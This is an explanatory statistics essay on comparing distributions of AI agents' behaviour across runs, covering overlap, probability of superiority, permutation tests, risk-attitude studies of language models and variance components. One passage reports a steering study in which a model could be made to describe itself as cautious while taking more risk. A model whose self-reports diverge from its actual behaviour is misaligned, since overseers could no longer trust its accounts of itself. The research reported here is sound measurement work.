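Perugini, Calignano and Pastore (2026), in *Not normal*, used simulations to test how accurately samples estimate d, the probability of superiority and overlap. They calculated overlap in two ways, with the formula for normal distributions and from smoothed curves, which make no assumption about the distributions' shape. In each simulation, they drew one sample from a standard normal distribution and another from a distribution with a mean of 0 or 2, a standard deviation of 1 or 5, and a symmetric or strongly skewed shape. They repeated this 2,000 times for each of the eight combinations at each of six sample sizes, from 10 to 1,000 per group.

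Cohen's d was accurate throughout. The overlap formula that assumes normal distributions was biased when the standard deviations differed, as expected. The smoothed overlap estimate had little bias, but its confidence intervals often missed the true value when the two populations were identical. The probability of superiority was biased whenever the means differed. This is surprising because counting pairs gives an unbiased estimate for any distributions.

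The likely explanation is an error in a formula. Perugini and colleagues describe counting pairs, leaving out ties, but they also print the probability of superiority as $\Phi(|d|/2)$. The usual formula comes from the psychologists McGraw and Wong, who introduced the measure in 1992 for normal distributions. The difference between two independent random scores has a variance of $s_1^2 + s_2^2$, so the probability that it is positive, as *Probability-of-Superiority SEM (PS-SEM)* also gives it, is

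$$\Phi\left(\frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}}\right)$$

When the standard deviations are equal, this becomes $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$. McGraw and Wong's own example confirms it. *CL*, a short teaching note on the measure, reports that they used mean heights of 69.7 inches for men and 64.3 for women, with standard deviations of 2.8 and 2.6, and found that a random man is taller than a random woman 92% of the time. The formula $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$ also gives 92%, while $\Phi(|d|/2)$ gives 84%. *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, a widely used primer, prints a third denominator, which amounts to $\Phi(d)$ and gives 98%. For the invented Agents A and B, the three formulas give 0.63, 0.59 and 0.68 respectively, and only 0.63 matches the count of pairs.

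For normal distributions with equal spread, $\Phi(|d|/2)$ is the chance of correctly guessing which group a single score came from, not the overlap itself. It equals $1 - OVL/2$.

If Perugini and colleagues used pair counting for the estimates and $\Phi(|d|/2)$ for the true values, or the other way round, the mismatch would produce the pattern they found. Both methods give 0.5 when the means are equal and the distributions are symmetric. When the means are two standard deviations apart, pair counting gives 0.92 and $\Phi(|d|/2)$ gives 0.84, and larger samples would not reduce this difference. Using $\Phi(|d|/2)$ for both would be unlikely to cause the bias, because their estimates of d were accurate. This explanation is an inference from the printed formulas, and checking it would require their code. But their result is not a good reason to avoid estimating the probability of superiority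 by counting pairs.

### Why few runs make the overlap look too small

When two populations are identical, estimates of their overlap tend to be too low, and that formula is not the cause. Two samples from the same distribution almost never match exactly, and every mismatch lowers the estimate. Because the true overlap is already 1, no overestimates can offset these errors.

The size of this bias is easy to approximate. With $n$ runs per agent, the difference between two observed shares has a variance of $2p_i(1-p_i)/n$. The average absolute value of a normal variable with mean zero is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ times its standard deviation. Adding up the levels and halving gives, for two agents with identical distributions,

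$$\text{average estimated overlap} \approx 1 - \frac{\sum_i \sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}}{\sqrt{\pi n}}$$

If both agents had the invented Agent A's distribution, the average estimated overlap would be about 0.90 with 100 runs each. With 10 runs each, the approximation gives 0.67 and an exact calculation gives 0.69. A researcher who compared two sets of 10 runs from the same agent would therefore typically conclude that almost a third of its behaviour had changed.

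The invented Agents A and B have a true overlap of 0.80, but with 10 runs each their average estimated overlap would be roughly 0.63, close to the 0.69 for identical agents. With 100 runs each, the average would be about 0.79, so the bias shrinks faster when the agents differ. *The underlap coefficient as a measure of a biomarker's discriminatory ability*, a 2025 paper on separating three patient groups, found a similar pattern with a more elaborate method. The bias remained mainly where the distributions nearly coincided, and it fell as the samples grew. The probability of superiority does not have this bias, and its average for Agents A and B is 0.63 at any number of runs.

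The same noise affects comparisons of individual categories. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (Garcia-Lorite and Merino, 2026) reports an experiment in which Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite named the best music album ever, 50 times in each condition. The paper counts an album's probability as changed if it moved by more than 0.06, or at least four runs. For an album with a true probability of 90% in both conditions, chance alone would produce such a change about a quarter of the time. Detecting rare answers takes even more runs. After the model read that the user disliked *The Dark Side of the Moon*, it named 7 different albums in 50 runs and 11 in 300.

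### Bins and kernels

The bias also depends on how finely the researcher divides the scores. With 100 runs per agent and identical distributions, the estimated overlap averages about 0.89 for five equally likely levels and 0.76 for twenty. Ecologists encountered the same problem when comparing the diets and habitats of species. *Bias in Estimating Niche Overlap* reports that all seven measures it examined, including one equivalent to overlap, became more biased as the number of resource types increased.

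Wider bins reduce the bias but can hide real differences. If a researcher recorded only whether each agent staked more than half the budget, the invented Agent A would do so in 20% of runs and Agent C in 40%. Their overlap would rise from 0.25 to 0.80, the same as the overlap between Agents A and B. Choosing the bins before looking at the scores at least prevents researchers from picking bins that give the answer they prefer.

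For continuous scores, the usual alternative to bins is a *kernel density estimate*, which places a small bump, often a bell curve, at every score and adds the bumps together. The width of the bumps is the *bandwidth*. A wide bandwidth blurs both distributions and usually raises the overlap, while a very narrow one leaves separate spikes that rarely coincide. For the exam scores of 22 male and 59 female students, Pastore and Calcagnì found an overlap of 0.66 with kernels and 0.91 with the normal formula. They attribute the difference to the irregular shapes of the distributions, but with only 22 men, some of it is probably sampling noise.

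Bell-shaped kernels are a poor choice for scores with hard limits. A kernel centred on a stake of 0% puts half of its area below zero. For the invented Agent C, about 45% of the estimated probability would fall on impossible stakes, below 0% or above 100%. Calignano, Perugini and colleagues (2026), in *How do my distributions differ?*, recommend using special kernels or transforming the scores first. The logit transformation they suggest for proportions, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, is infinite at 0 and 1, so it would not work for Agent C either. With five stake levels, the simplest solution is to count the runs at each level instead of using a kernel.

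A researcher can also fit a standard type of curve to each set of scores and calculate how far the curves overlap. If the type is right, this needs less data than estimating the whole shape, because the researcher estimates only a few numbers. In simulations with exponential distributions, *Overlap Coefficients Based on Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2017) found that the bias was close to zero with more than 50 observations.

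Rahman (2025), in *Beyond Group Means and Into the World of Individuals*, applied this method to data that resemble repeated runs of one agent. Ten people each completed 4,000 trials of a visual search task, 500 in each of eight conditions, and Rahman fitted a curve to each person's response times in each condition. Six people's curves hardly changed between conditions. The other four people's curves changed depending on whether the target was present, but not with the number of objects on the screen. Differences between people looked much larger than the changes within any one person. Pooling everyone's trials would have mixed the two, just as pooling runs from several models would mix differences between models with changes within each model.

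### Testing whether two agents differ

A *bootstrap* interval, which comes from repeatedly resampling the observed runs, does not remove the bias. Resampling adds more mismatches to those already in the data, so when two agents are identical the interval will usually lie below the true overlap of 1. This helps explain why the intervals in the simulations by Perugini and colleagues did badly in that case. R-universe's *Package 'overlapping'* (2026), a manual for free software that calculates overlap, includes a bootstrap function.

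Calignano and colleagues propose a *permutation test* instead. The software calculates the non-overlap, $1 - OVL$, for the observed scores. It then shuffles the labels that show which group each score came from and recalculates the non-overlap, repeating this thousands of times. If $b$ of $B$ shuffles give at least as much non-overlap as the real labels, the p-value is $(b+1)/(B+1)$. The shuffled groups are the same size as the real ones, so they have the same kind of chance mismatch, and the comparison accounts for the bias. For the invented Agents A and B, shuffled labels would give an average non-overlap of about 0.11. Only a few shuffles in a hundred would reach the observed 0.20, so the difference is probably real.

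In their example, 29 people read common and rare English words, and the response times in the two conditions had an overlap of 0.64. Only 23 of 3,000 shuffles gave at least as much non-overlap, so p was 24/3,001, or 0.008. A t-test of the means gave p = 0.16. The variances were equal, but the medians differed by twice as much as the means and the distributions were skewed to different degrees, so the permutation test could detect more than the difference in means.

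Calignano and colleagues also simulated 540,000 data sets to compare the permutation test with five older tests, including the t-test and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares cumulative distributions. When there was no difference, the permutation test reported one about 5% of the time, as intended. It reached good power with about 50 observations per group, fewer than the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test needed. However, two thirds of the simulated scenarios involved unequal standard deviations, which favours a test that responds to any kind of difference. They expect that a test of means may be more powerful when only the mean matters.

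Shuffling individual runs assumes they are exchangeable. If runs are clustered, for example by a shared prompt wording, the researcher has to shuffle or resample in a way that accounts for the clusters.

A large p-value doesn't show that two agents are the same. To show that, Calignano and colleagues suggest testing whether the overlap exceeds a threshold fixed in advance, such as 0.90. Checking only whether the observed overlap is above 0.90 would not work. With 100 runs each, two agents that both behaved like the invented Agent A would have an observed overlap of only 0.90 on average, so about half of such comparisons would fail the check.

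### Deciding what counts as the same answer

When agents produce text, someone has to decide which answers belong in the same category before doing any of these calculations. Garcia-Lorite and Merino show how much this matters in an experiment on classifying borrowers. They gave Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite the details of a borrower with an income of €60,000, debt payments of €24,000 and no missed payments. The prompt also contained the rules, which class a borrower as a medium risk if debt payments take between 30% and 50% of income. This borrower's take 40%. They used five wordings of the question and three temperatures (0.8, 1.3 and 2.0), with 100 runs each.

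The only answers given were "Medium", which is correct, and "High", which is wrong, so the total variation distance between two wordings is the absolute difference in their error rates. The overlap between a wording's answers and those of an ideal agent that always answers "Medium" is the wording's share of correct answers.

The error rate depended heavily on the wording. Asking the model to review the borrower's debt ratio before answering was not enough to correct the errors, and some alternative wordings made them more frequent. One wording asked for the classification first and an explanation on the next line. In some of those runs, the model first answered "High risk", worked out the ratio in its explanation, and then corrected the answer to "Medium risk". Garcia-Lorite and Merino counted these as errors because they recorded the first classification. If they had counted the final one,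 every run with that wording would have been correct.

Both ways of scoring are defensible. A program that reads only the first line would reject the borrower, but a loan officer who reads the whole answer would not. If the agent had corrected itself this way in a fifth of the runs, the two scorings of the same 100 texts would have an overlap of 0.80, as low as that between the invented Agents A and B.

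## What studies of risk-taking show when read this way

In most studies of human risk-taking, the choices of women and men have an overlap of at least 0.80, the figure for the invented Agents A and B. Yet economists have often summarized these studies by saying that women are more risk averse than men. The economist Julie Nelson examined whether the data support that statement, and her analysis applies equally to the claim that Agent B takes more risk than Agent A.

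### Averages and individuals

*The power of stereotyping and confirmation bias to overwhelm accurate assessment* (Nelson, 2014) contrasts the statement that women are more risk averse than men with the narrower statement that the men and women in one sample differed in average risk aversion by a statistically significant amount. The broad statement sounds like a fact about women and men as such, while the narrower one only compares two averages in one study.

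The working paper *Are Women Really More Risk-Averse than Men?* (Nelson, 2012) distinguishes three readings of the sentence "women are more risk-averse than men". As a universal claim, it means that every woman is more cautious than every man, and one woman who is less cautious than one man disproves it. As a generic claim, it means that caution is part of being a woman, as stripes are part of being a tiger. A few exceptions, such as albino tigers, don't refute a generic claim, and counting cases doesn't establish one. For example, people accept "ducks lay eggs" although only a minority of ducks do, and reject "Canadians are right-handed" although most are. As an aggregate claim, the sentence means only that the women in some study were more cautious on average than the men.

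A difference in means supports only the aggregate claim. Nelson worries that readers still infer the generic or universal claim, and expect the next woman they meet to be more cautious than the next man.

The claim that Agent B takes more risk than Agent A has the same three readings. The universal reading is false, since Agent A staked more in 2,475 of the 10,000 possible pairs of invented runs. The aggregate reading is true, because Agent B staked 12.5 points more on average over 100 runs. The generic reading is that Agent B is bold by nature and will also take more risk than Agent A on other tasks and prompts. The invented runs provide no evidence for or against this, because they all come from one task in one condition.

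### The Index of Similarity

Nelson reports Cohen's d together with a measure she calls the Index of Similarity:

$$IS = 1 - \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \left|\frac{f_i}{F} - \frac{m_i}{M}\right|$$

Here $f_i$ of the $F$ women and $m_i$ of the $M$ men fall into category $i$. This is the same quantity as the overlap for categories. Nelson derived it from the index of dissimilarity, which she traces to a 1955 paper by Duncan and Duncan. Researchers have long used that index to study racial segregation in housing. There the categories are neighbourhoods, and the sum after the minus sign is the share of either group that would have to move for both groups to have the same distribution.

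With groups of equal size, an index of 0.80 means that 80% of the women could each pair up with a different man who behaved identically. Any difference in means then comes from the people left over. Pairing the runs of the invented Agents A and B leaves 20 runs of each unpaired. In those runs, Agent A stakes 25% on average and Agent B stakes 87.5%, a gap of 62.5 points. The unpaired runs are a fifth of each agent's total, so they account for the whole 12.5-point difference between the agents' means.

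Nelson (2015), the journal version of the working paper, covers 35 works from economics, finance and decision science. Most standardised differences between men and women were well below one standard deviation, and the overlap was generally above 80%. Her 2014 article examines 18 economics publications from that review in more detail. In 14 of them, no statistically significant d in the direction of greater male risk-taking exceeded 0.5, and only one of the 18 contained a d above 1. The overlap index ranged from 0.60 to 0.96. For comparison, the sex difference in height is about d = 2.6, which corresponds to an overlap of 0.19 if heights follow bell curves with equal spread.

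The index values in the 2014 article are probably too low. Nelson calculated them only where the original study had found a significant difference, which leaves out the most similar groups. Chance differences between samples also lower any estimate of overlap. One of the larger differences was among Italian fund managers who rated their own caution on a six-point scale, where d was about 0.4 and the index about 0.7. Two bell curves with that d would overlap by 0.84. The shapes of the two distributions may explain part of the gap, but some of it would also arise by chance in a comparison with about 200 people and six categories.

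Nelson uses the fund managers to test a recommendation from two of the studies, that women should have women as investment advisers. If women clients answer like women managers, a randomly chosen woman manager would share a client's attitude to risk 37.5% of the time and a randomly chosen man 25% of the time. Nelson considers this a small loss. A third fewer matches isn't trivial, but her better argument is that an adviser can ask clients how much risk they want. By the same calculation for the invented agents, two runs of Agent B stake the same amount 25% of the time, which is no more often than a run of Agent B and a run of Agent A do.

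Context can matter more than group membership. In an experiment by Carr and Steele, which Nelson describes, one group recorded their gender and then did a lottery exercise presented as a test of mathematical ability. The difference between men and women exceeded d = 1. Another group did the same exercise presented as a puzzle and recorded their gender afterwards, and the difference was not significant. Filippin and Crosetto (2016) found gender differences in fewer than 10% of the studies they reviewed, and a negligible difference when they pooled the data. The differences tended to appear when the method of measuring risk-taking included a safe option and fixed probabilities. A researcher who used only such a method could easily have attributed the whole difference to gender when it was partly due to the method.

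### Six models on three tasks

The generic reading is sometimes right, but whether it holds for language models has to be tested. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) argue that most of the models they tested have a stable attitude to risk across different kinds of task. They gave six models three tasks: flying a drone through hidden winds, assigning an urgency level to a simulated patient, and dividing a portfolio among assets of low, medium and high volatility. In each task the model rated the danger from 0 to 100, and the researchers sorted its decision into one of five levels, from most cautious to most aggressive. The researchers wanted the ratings to distinguish a model that underestimates danger from one that recognises and accepts it.

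Sun and colleagues first measured how much each model varied across repeated runs under the same conditions. For each task, each model made 30 runs in each of three conditions (low, moderate and high risk), with its memory reset before every run. For the danger ratings, they report the *relative standard deviation*, the standard deviation divided by the mean. For the decisions, they report the *dominant-class share*, the percentage of runs with similar danger ratings in which the decision fell into the most common of the five levels.

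| Model | Relative standard deviation of danger ratings | Dominant-class share of decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.2% | 99.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.0% | 95.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 87.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 7.0% | 88.0% |
| Grok 4 | 16.1% | 80.3% |
| Qwen3-Max | 20.2% | 96.3% |

These figures are averages over the three tasks, and some results differed greatly between tasks. Qwen3-Max's danger ratings had a relative standard deviation of 51.6% in the drone task and 1.5% in the portfolio task. Grok 4's dominant-class share was 97% in the portfolio task and 66% in the patient task.

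The relative standard deviation is a poor way to rank models by consistency because it depends on the mean. In the invented data, it is 57% for Agent A and 49% for Agent B, so Agent B looks steadier even though its standard deviation is larger. If the researcher recorded the share kept in cash instead of the share at risk, the figures would be 44% and 63%, and Agent A would look steadier. A model that rates most situations as fairly safe will also have a higher relative standard deviation than one that rates them as dangerous, even if their ratings vary by the same number of points.

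The dominant-class share describes decisions only among runs with similar danger ratings. It leaves out any variation in decisions that accompanies differences in the ratings, though someone deploying the model would still face that variation. In the drone task, the model gave its danger rating after the flight, when it reviewed what had happened, so the rating can't have guided the flight and may partly reflect how cautiously the model flew.

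### Whether the ranking shows a disposition

To compare tasks, Sun and colleagues collected another 100 runs per model and task, with randomly varied conditions. They fitted a curve showing a model's expected decision at each danger rating, and used the curve's average height to measure the model's attitude to risk. They then ranked the six models from most cautious to boldest in each task.

Five of the six models ranked in the same order on all three tasks. Grok 4 was the most cautious model with patients and portfolios but the boldest with the drone. Kendall's W, a measure of agreement between rankings that runs from 0 to 1, is 1.00 without Grok 4 and about 0.62 with it. Sun and colleagues emphasise the first figure. With Grok 4 included, the rank correlation is 1.00 between the patient and portfolio tasks, but only 0.33 between the drone task and either of the others (p = 0.469).

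The agreement among the other five models is hard to explain by chance, even though the excluded model was the one that didn't fit. Three random rankings of five models have a 1 in 14,400 chance of agreeing completely. The researchers could have excluded any of the six models, so the chance of finding perfect agreement after one exclusion is at most six times that, or 1 in 2,400.

These rankings don't establish that each model has a fixed level of boldness. Ranks don't show whether the models are far apart or nearly identical, and they would stay the same if every model became much bolder in one task. Sun and colleagues also found that the steepness of the curves, or how strongly decisions responded to perceived danger, did not rank the models consistently across tasks. Three tasks are a small sample of what an agent might do, and even there one of the six models, Grok 4, reversed its position.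 The results justify saying that five of six models kept their order on these three tasks. Expecting a seventh model or a fourth task to follow the same pattern relies on the generic reading, to which Grok 4 is already a counterexample.

Sun and colleagues compared the six models with 100 people and found that the models covered a much narrower range of attitudes. They suggest that training the models on human feedback averages out human differences. But a range grows with sample size. Six draws from a bell curve span about 2.5 standard deviations on average and 100 draws span about 5, so the people would have covered about twice the range even if models and people varied equally. Comparing standard deviations would avoid this problem, although a standard deviation from six models is very imprecise.

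### Consistent answers to the wrong question

A model can also be consistent for reasons unrelated to risk. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave 56 models 29 psychological instruments, 24 on risk-taking and the rest on personality. They separate a *trait*, such as a taste for risk, from a *response bias*, such as a preference for high numbers or for the second of two options, regardless of content.

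Separating them requires items that point in opposite directions. For example, someone prone to worry should agree with "I worry about things" and disagree with "I keep my cool". Someone who simply likes high numbers will agree with both. Meyer and colleagues write the answer $x_{ij}$ of respondent $i$ to item $j$ as

$$x_{ij} = m + k_j(\theta_i - m) + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

where $m$ is the midpoint of the scale, $\theta_i$ the trait, $b_i$ the bias and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ random error. The sign $k_j$ is +1 for items that point towards the trait and −1 for reversed items. On a scale from 1 to 5, a model that answers 4 to both kinds of item has an estimated trait of exactly 3, the midpoint, and an estimated bias of 1.

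Respondents who score high on the ordinary items will score low on the reversed ones if traits explain the differences between respondents, and high on both if bias does. If the correlation between the two scores is $\rho$, bias accounts for $(1+\rho)/2$ of the variation between respondents. On the neuroticism scale, the correlation was −0.82 among nearly 21,000 people and +0.68 among the 56 models, so bias accounts for 9% of the variation between people and 84% between models. Across all five personality traits, the shares were 9–16% for people and 81–90% for models.

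Those percentages are for personality, but the risk instruments had the same problem. In instruments where nearly all the items were scored in the same direction, the models' answers were consistent enough across items that a psychologist would normally take them as evidence of a real trait. That consistency fell to around zero in instruments where half the items were reversed. Lotteries and other behavioural tasks did no better than questionnaires. If the risky option is always the second one, a model that prefers second options will appear consistently risk-seeking.

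Repeating the runs doesn't reveal this, because a strong response bias will also appear in all 30 runs. A dominant-class share near 100% could therefore reflect a stable attitude to risk or a stable preference for large numbers. In the invented task, the researcher could test for such a preference by listing the possible stakes from 0% to 100% in half of the runs and from 100% to 0% in the other half. An agent that really prefers small stakes will choose them in both lists.

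The same objection applies to the danger ratings that Sun and colleagues used. Suppose two models make identical decisions, but one rates every situation 20 points more dangerous. At any given rating, that model will appear to accept more risk than the other, so its curve will be higher and it will rank as bolder. If it gives high ratings in all three tasks, the ranking will be as stable as the one they found. There is no evidence that this happened, but it would be worth checking before calling the ranking a risk personality.

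The evidence from Meyer and colleagues also has limits. Most of the models they tested were open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and half of the open-weight models had 7.5 billion or fewer. The ten proprietary models had about half as much bias on average. All the models answered at temperature 0, and each counted as a single respondent, so the study measures differences between models rather than variation between runs. The study shows that instruments designed for people can create an apparent profile where no trait exists, but Meyer and colleagues warn against concluding that language models have no dispositions.

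### Saying and doing

Many of the risk instruments ask respondents to describe themselves, which takes much less work than observing an agent over hundreds of runs. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, tested whether self-reports and behaviour are linked inside a model. They used *activation steering*, which adds a fixed pattern of numbers, called a direction, to the model's internal activity while it works. If one internal disposition governed both a model's reported and actual risk-taking, a direction that changed one should also change the other.

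One study built steering directions from several sources and tested them on four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Two questionnaires measured self-reported risk-taking. A card game and a balloon game measured behaviour by how much risk the model took for a larger reward. Steering counted as effective if it changed the outcome by more than 3.5 times the standard deviation of the changes produced by random directions.

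Directions built from descriptions of risk-loving people changed the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and questionnaire, but changed behaviour in none. Directions built from the model's own choices in the games changed behaviour in all 16 combinations, but had only weak effects on self-report. Directions built from instructions such as to take maximum risks often changed both. But most of their effect on behaviour came from cues about quantity, such as telling the model to flip as many cards as possible, and only 32% of the effect remained after the researchers removed such cues. By combining directions, the researchers could make a model describe itself as more cautious while it took more risk, or the opposite.

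The directions built from a model's own choices had a median effect on behaviour of 42 standard deviations. These are standard deviations of the effects of random directions, not of repeated runs, so the figure is not a Cohen's d. It shows that the effect was far larger than chance would produce, but not how much more risk a model would take. The directions kept only 7% of their effect when Kocielnik and colleagues tried them on the other game, so they seem to alter a part of the model specific to one game rather than a general appetite for risk.

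The experiment shows that the two kinds of risk-taking can differ, but it doesn't show how often they do in a model that nobody has steered. It also has no run-to-run variation, because each game was a single decision and the researchers read the results from the probabilities of the possible answers. Still, it gives a good reason not to substitute a questionnaire for runs of the task itself.

### When the condition matters more than the model

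Differences between conditions can be much larger than the ones Nelson reviewed. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) had six models play a simulated slot machine, starting each game with $100. Each bet had a 30% chance of winning and paid three times the stake, so the model lost 10% of its stake on average and did best by not playing. In one version every bet was $10, and in the other the model could choose any bet from $5 to $100. Each model played 1,600 games of each version, spread over 32 prompts.

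LLaMA-3.1-8B went bankrupt in 0.4% of games when its bets were fixed and 72.3% when it chose its own. The overlap between the two sets of outcomes is 0.28, and Cohen's h is about 1.9. All six models went bankrupt more often when they chose their bets, with rates from 0 to 3.1% for fixed bets and from about 5% to 72% for chosen ones. Calling LLaMA-3.1-8B cautious or reckless would be meaningless without stating whether it chose its bets.

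Part of this contrast comes from the rules of the game. With fixed bets of $10, a model has to lose at least ten times to go bankrupt, while a model that chooses its bets can go bankrupt in one round by betting everything. Lee and colleagues therefore ran further games in which both versions had the same maximum bet. Averaged over three models, the bankruptcy rate was still higher at every maximum when models chose their bets, by 7.3 to 45.3 percentage points.

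They also gave LLaMA-3.1-8B one freedom at a time. It went bankrupt in 2% of games when every bet was $70, and in 5% when it chose a fixed bet of up to $70 at the start. When it could choose a new bet of up to $70 after every round, the rate was 85%. When the maximum was raised to its whole balance, the rate was 80%. Being able to choose a new bet after a loss therefore made the largest difference. The model usually stopped at its first loss when the bet was fixed, but played about 16 rounds when it could change the bet.

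The size of this effect depends on the model. In a separate comparison, bankruptcies rose from 6% with fixed bets to 82% with revisable bets for LLaMA-3.1-8B, but only from 1% to 15% for Gemma-2-9B. In many of the fixed-bet games, the model never bet, so the comparison also reflects how often the models started to play. All six models are small or old by current standards, so the rates themselves are a poor guide to newer agents.

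### Small differences in the tails

Gemma-2-9B went bankrupt 15 times as often in one of those two versions as in the other, a difference that would matter to an owner whose money was at stake. Yet its outcomes in the two versions have an overlap of 0.86, which is higher than the overlap between the invented Agents A and B, so by that measure the model behaved much the same in both.

A high overlap can therefore give false reassurance about rare events. An overlap of 0.80 guarantees that the probability of any outcome differs by at most 20 percentage points. That is a moderate change for an outcome that happens in half of runs, but it could also mean that an outcome that otherwise never happens occurs in one run in five. In the invented example, Agent A stakes its whole budget in 5% of runs and Agent B in 15%, so Agent B does it three times as often even though the overlap is 0.80.

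Nelson accepts a version of this point in her working paper, noting that if employers promote only the very best performers, even a small difference in average ability could have a substantial effect on who gets promoted. For two bell curves with equal spread and d = 0.35, the overlap is 0.86, but the higher group has 2.2 times as many members more than two standard deviations above the lower group's mean and 3.0 times as many more than three above it. The ratio keeps growing further out. Behaviour scores are often far from bell-shaped, though, so someone interested in extreme outcomes should count them instead of calculating them from d.

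Small differences also add up over many runs. For single runs, the invented Agent B's probability of superiority over Agent A is only 0.63. If the runs are independent, Agent B's total over ten runs exceeds Agent A's with a probability of about 0.86, and its total over 100 runs is almost certain to be larger. Over $n$ runs, the difference between the totals grows with $n$ but its standard deviation grows only with $\sqrt{n}$, so d for the totals is $\sqrt{n}$ times d for single runs. With a budget of $1,000 per run, Agent B would put about $12,500 more at risk than Agent A over 100 runs. The overlap between single runs would matter little to a bank that ran either agent thousands of times a day.

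Someone who must avoid even one total loss needs to know the chance that the agent stakes everything in at least one run. Over ten independent runs, this chance is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or 40%, for Agent A and $1 - 0.85^{10}$, or 80%, for Agent B. Over 50 runs, it is 92% for Agent A and almost 100% for Agent B, so choosing the more cautious agent would no longer help much.

The objection is therefore right that a difference can matter despite high overlap, but this doesn't justify the generic claim. Agent B's higher rate of extreme bets is an aggregate result from one condition, and a different prompt could reduce or reverse it. The size of the difference is also uncertain, because it comes from 5 runs of one agent and 15 of the other. The approximate 95% interval for the ratio between the two rates runs from 1.1 to 8, so Agent B might stake everything only slightly more often than Agent A or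 many times as often.

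## Dividing the variance among tasks, prompts and runs

The intervals calculated so far treat the invented Agent A's 100 runs as independent observations from one condition. Suppose the researcher had actually used ten wordings of the prompt, with ten runs each. Runs with the same wording would tend to resemble each other, and the standard deviation of 25 points would combine variation in the average stake between wordings with variation in the stake between runs of the same wording. A user who always gives the agent the same prompt sees only the variation between runs.

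### Splitting the total

Let $x_{ij}$ be the score of run $j$ with wording $i$, $\bar{x}_i$ the mean for that wording and $\bar{x}$ the overall mean. The distance of any run from the overall mean has two parts:

$$x_{ij} - \bar{x} = (\bar{x}_i - \bar{x}) + (x_{ij} - \bar{x}_i)$$

Squaring both sides and adding up over all the runs produces two sums of squares and a cross term. The cross term is zero, because the deviations from a group's own mean always add up to zero. With $g$ groups of $m$ runs, this leaves

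$$\sum_i\sum_j (x_{ij} - \bar{x})^2 = m\sum_i (\bar{x}_i - \bar{x})^2 + \sum_i\sum_j (x_{ij} - \bar{x}_i)^2$$

The left side is the total variation, and the right side splits it into variation between groups and variation within them. The equation follows from algebra alone, so it holds for any scores.

The between-group share of the total is easy to calculate, but it is too high on average. Each wording's mean is a noisy estimate from ten runs, so the ten means would differ somewhat even if wording had no effect. Correcting for this noise requires a statistical model of how the scores arise.

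### The one-way random-effects model

The simplest such model is

$$x_{ij} = \mu + a_i + e_{ij}$$

where $\mu$ is the long-run average, $a_i$ is the shift that wording $i$ causes, and $e_{ij}$ is whatever else differs in run $j$. The shifts have variance $\sigma_b^2$ and the remainders have variance $\sigma_w^2$. These are the *variance components*. "One-way" means that there is one grouping factor, and "random-effects" means that the model treats the ten wordings as a random sample of possible wordings, which a researcher would have to justify.

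To estimate the components, the researcher divides each sum of squares by its degrees of freedom, which gives two *mean squares*:

$$MS_b = \frac{m\sum_i (\bar{x}_i - \bar{x})^2}{g-1}, \qquad MS_w = \frac{\sum_i\sum_j (x_{ij} - \bar{x}_i)^2}{g(m-1)}$$

The within-group mean square estimates $\sigma_w^2$ directly. The mean of $m$ runs has variance $\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2/m$, and $MS_b$ is $m$ times the observed variance of those means, so it averages $m\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2$. Subtracting one from the other isolates the between-group component:

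$$\hat{\sigma}_w^2 = MS_w, \qquad \hat{\sigma}_b^2 = \frac{MS_b - MS_w}{m}$$

The second estimate can be negative if the group means are closer together than noise alone would usually make them. Researchers normally report a negative estimate as zero.

Agent A is invented, so we can state its variance components directly. They are 370 between wordings and 247 within a wording, equivalent to standard deviations of 19.2 and 15.7 points. The components add up to 617, close to the variance of about 623 calculated from the counts.

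The *intraclass correlation*, or ICC, is the share of the total that lies between groups:

$$ICC = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2} = \frac{370}{617} = 0.60$$

It is also the correlation between two runs with the same wording, because the shift $a_i$ is the only thing they have in common. Averaging $k$ runs per wording divides the within-group component by $k$, so the ICC for such an average is

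$$ICC_k = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2/k} = \frac{k \cdot ICC}{1 + (k-1) \cdot ICC}$$

Papers often write the two versions as ICC(1,1) and ICC(1,k). In the invented example, the figure for ten runs per wording is 0.94, so someone looking for the wording that makes Agent A boldest could rely fairly well on the ten-run averages. Similarity among runs of the same wording is a drawback, however, when estimating Agent A's average stake over all wordings, because the more alike those runs are, the less each extra one adds.

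### Why 100 runs can be worth 16

If all $n$ runs were independent, the variance of their mean would be $\sigma^2/n$. With groups of $m$, each run also shares its group with $m-1$ others, and each of those pairs has a covariance of $ICC \times \sigma^2$. Including these covariances gives

$$\text{Var}(\bar{x}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,[1 + (m-1) \cdot ICC]$$

The term in brackets is the *design effect*, which survey statisticians use when they interview several people from the same household or village. For the invented Agent A, it is $1 + 9 \times 0.60 = 6.4$. The 100 runs therefore carry about as much information about the mean as roughly 16 independent runs (100 / 6.4).

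The standard error rises from 2.5 to 6.3 points. The multiplier should also be 2.26 instead of 1.96, because ten wordings give only a rough estimate of how much wordings differ. The 95% interval for the mean stake is then about 30 to 58, compared with 38.9 to 48.6 in the earlier calculation. Another 900 runs with the same ten wordings would only raise the equivalent number of independent runs from 15.6 to 16.6.

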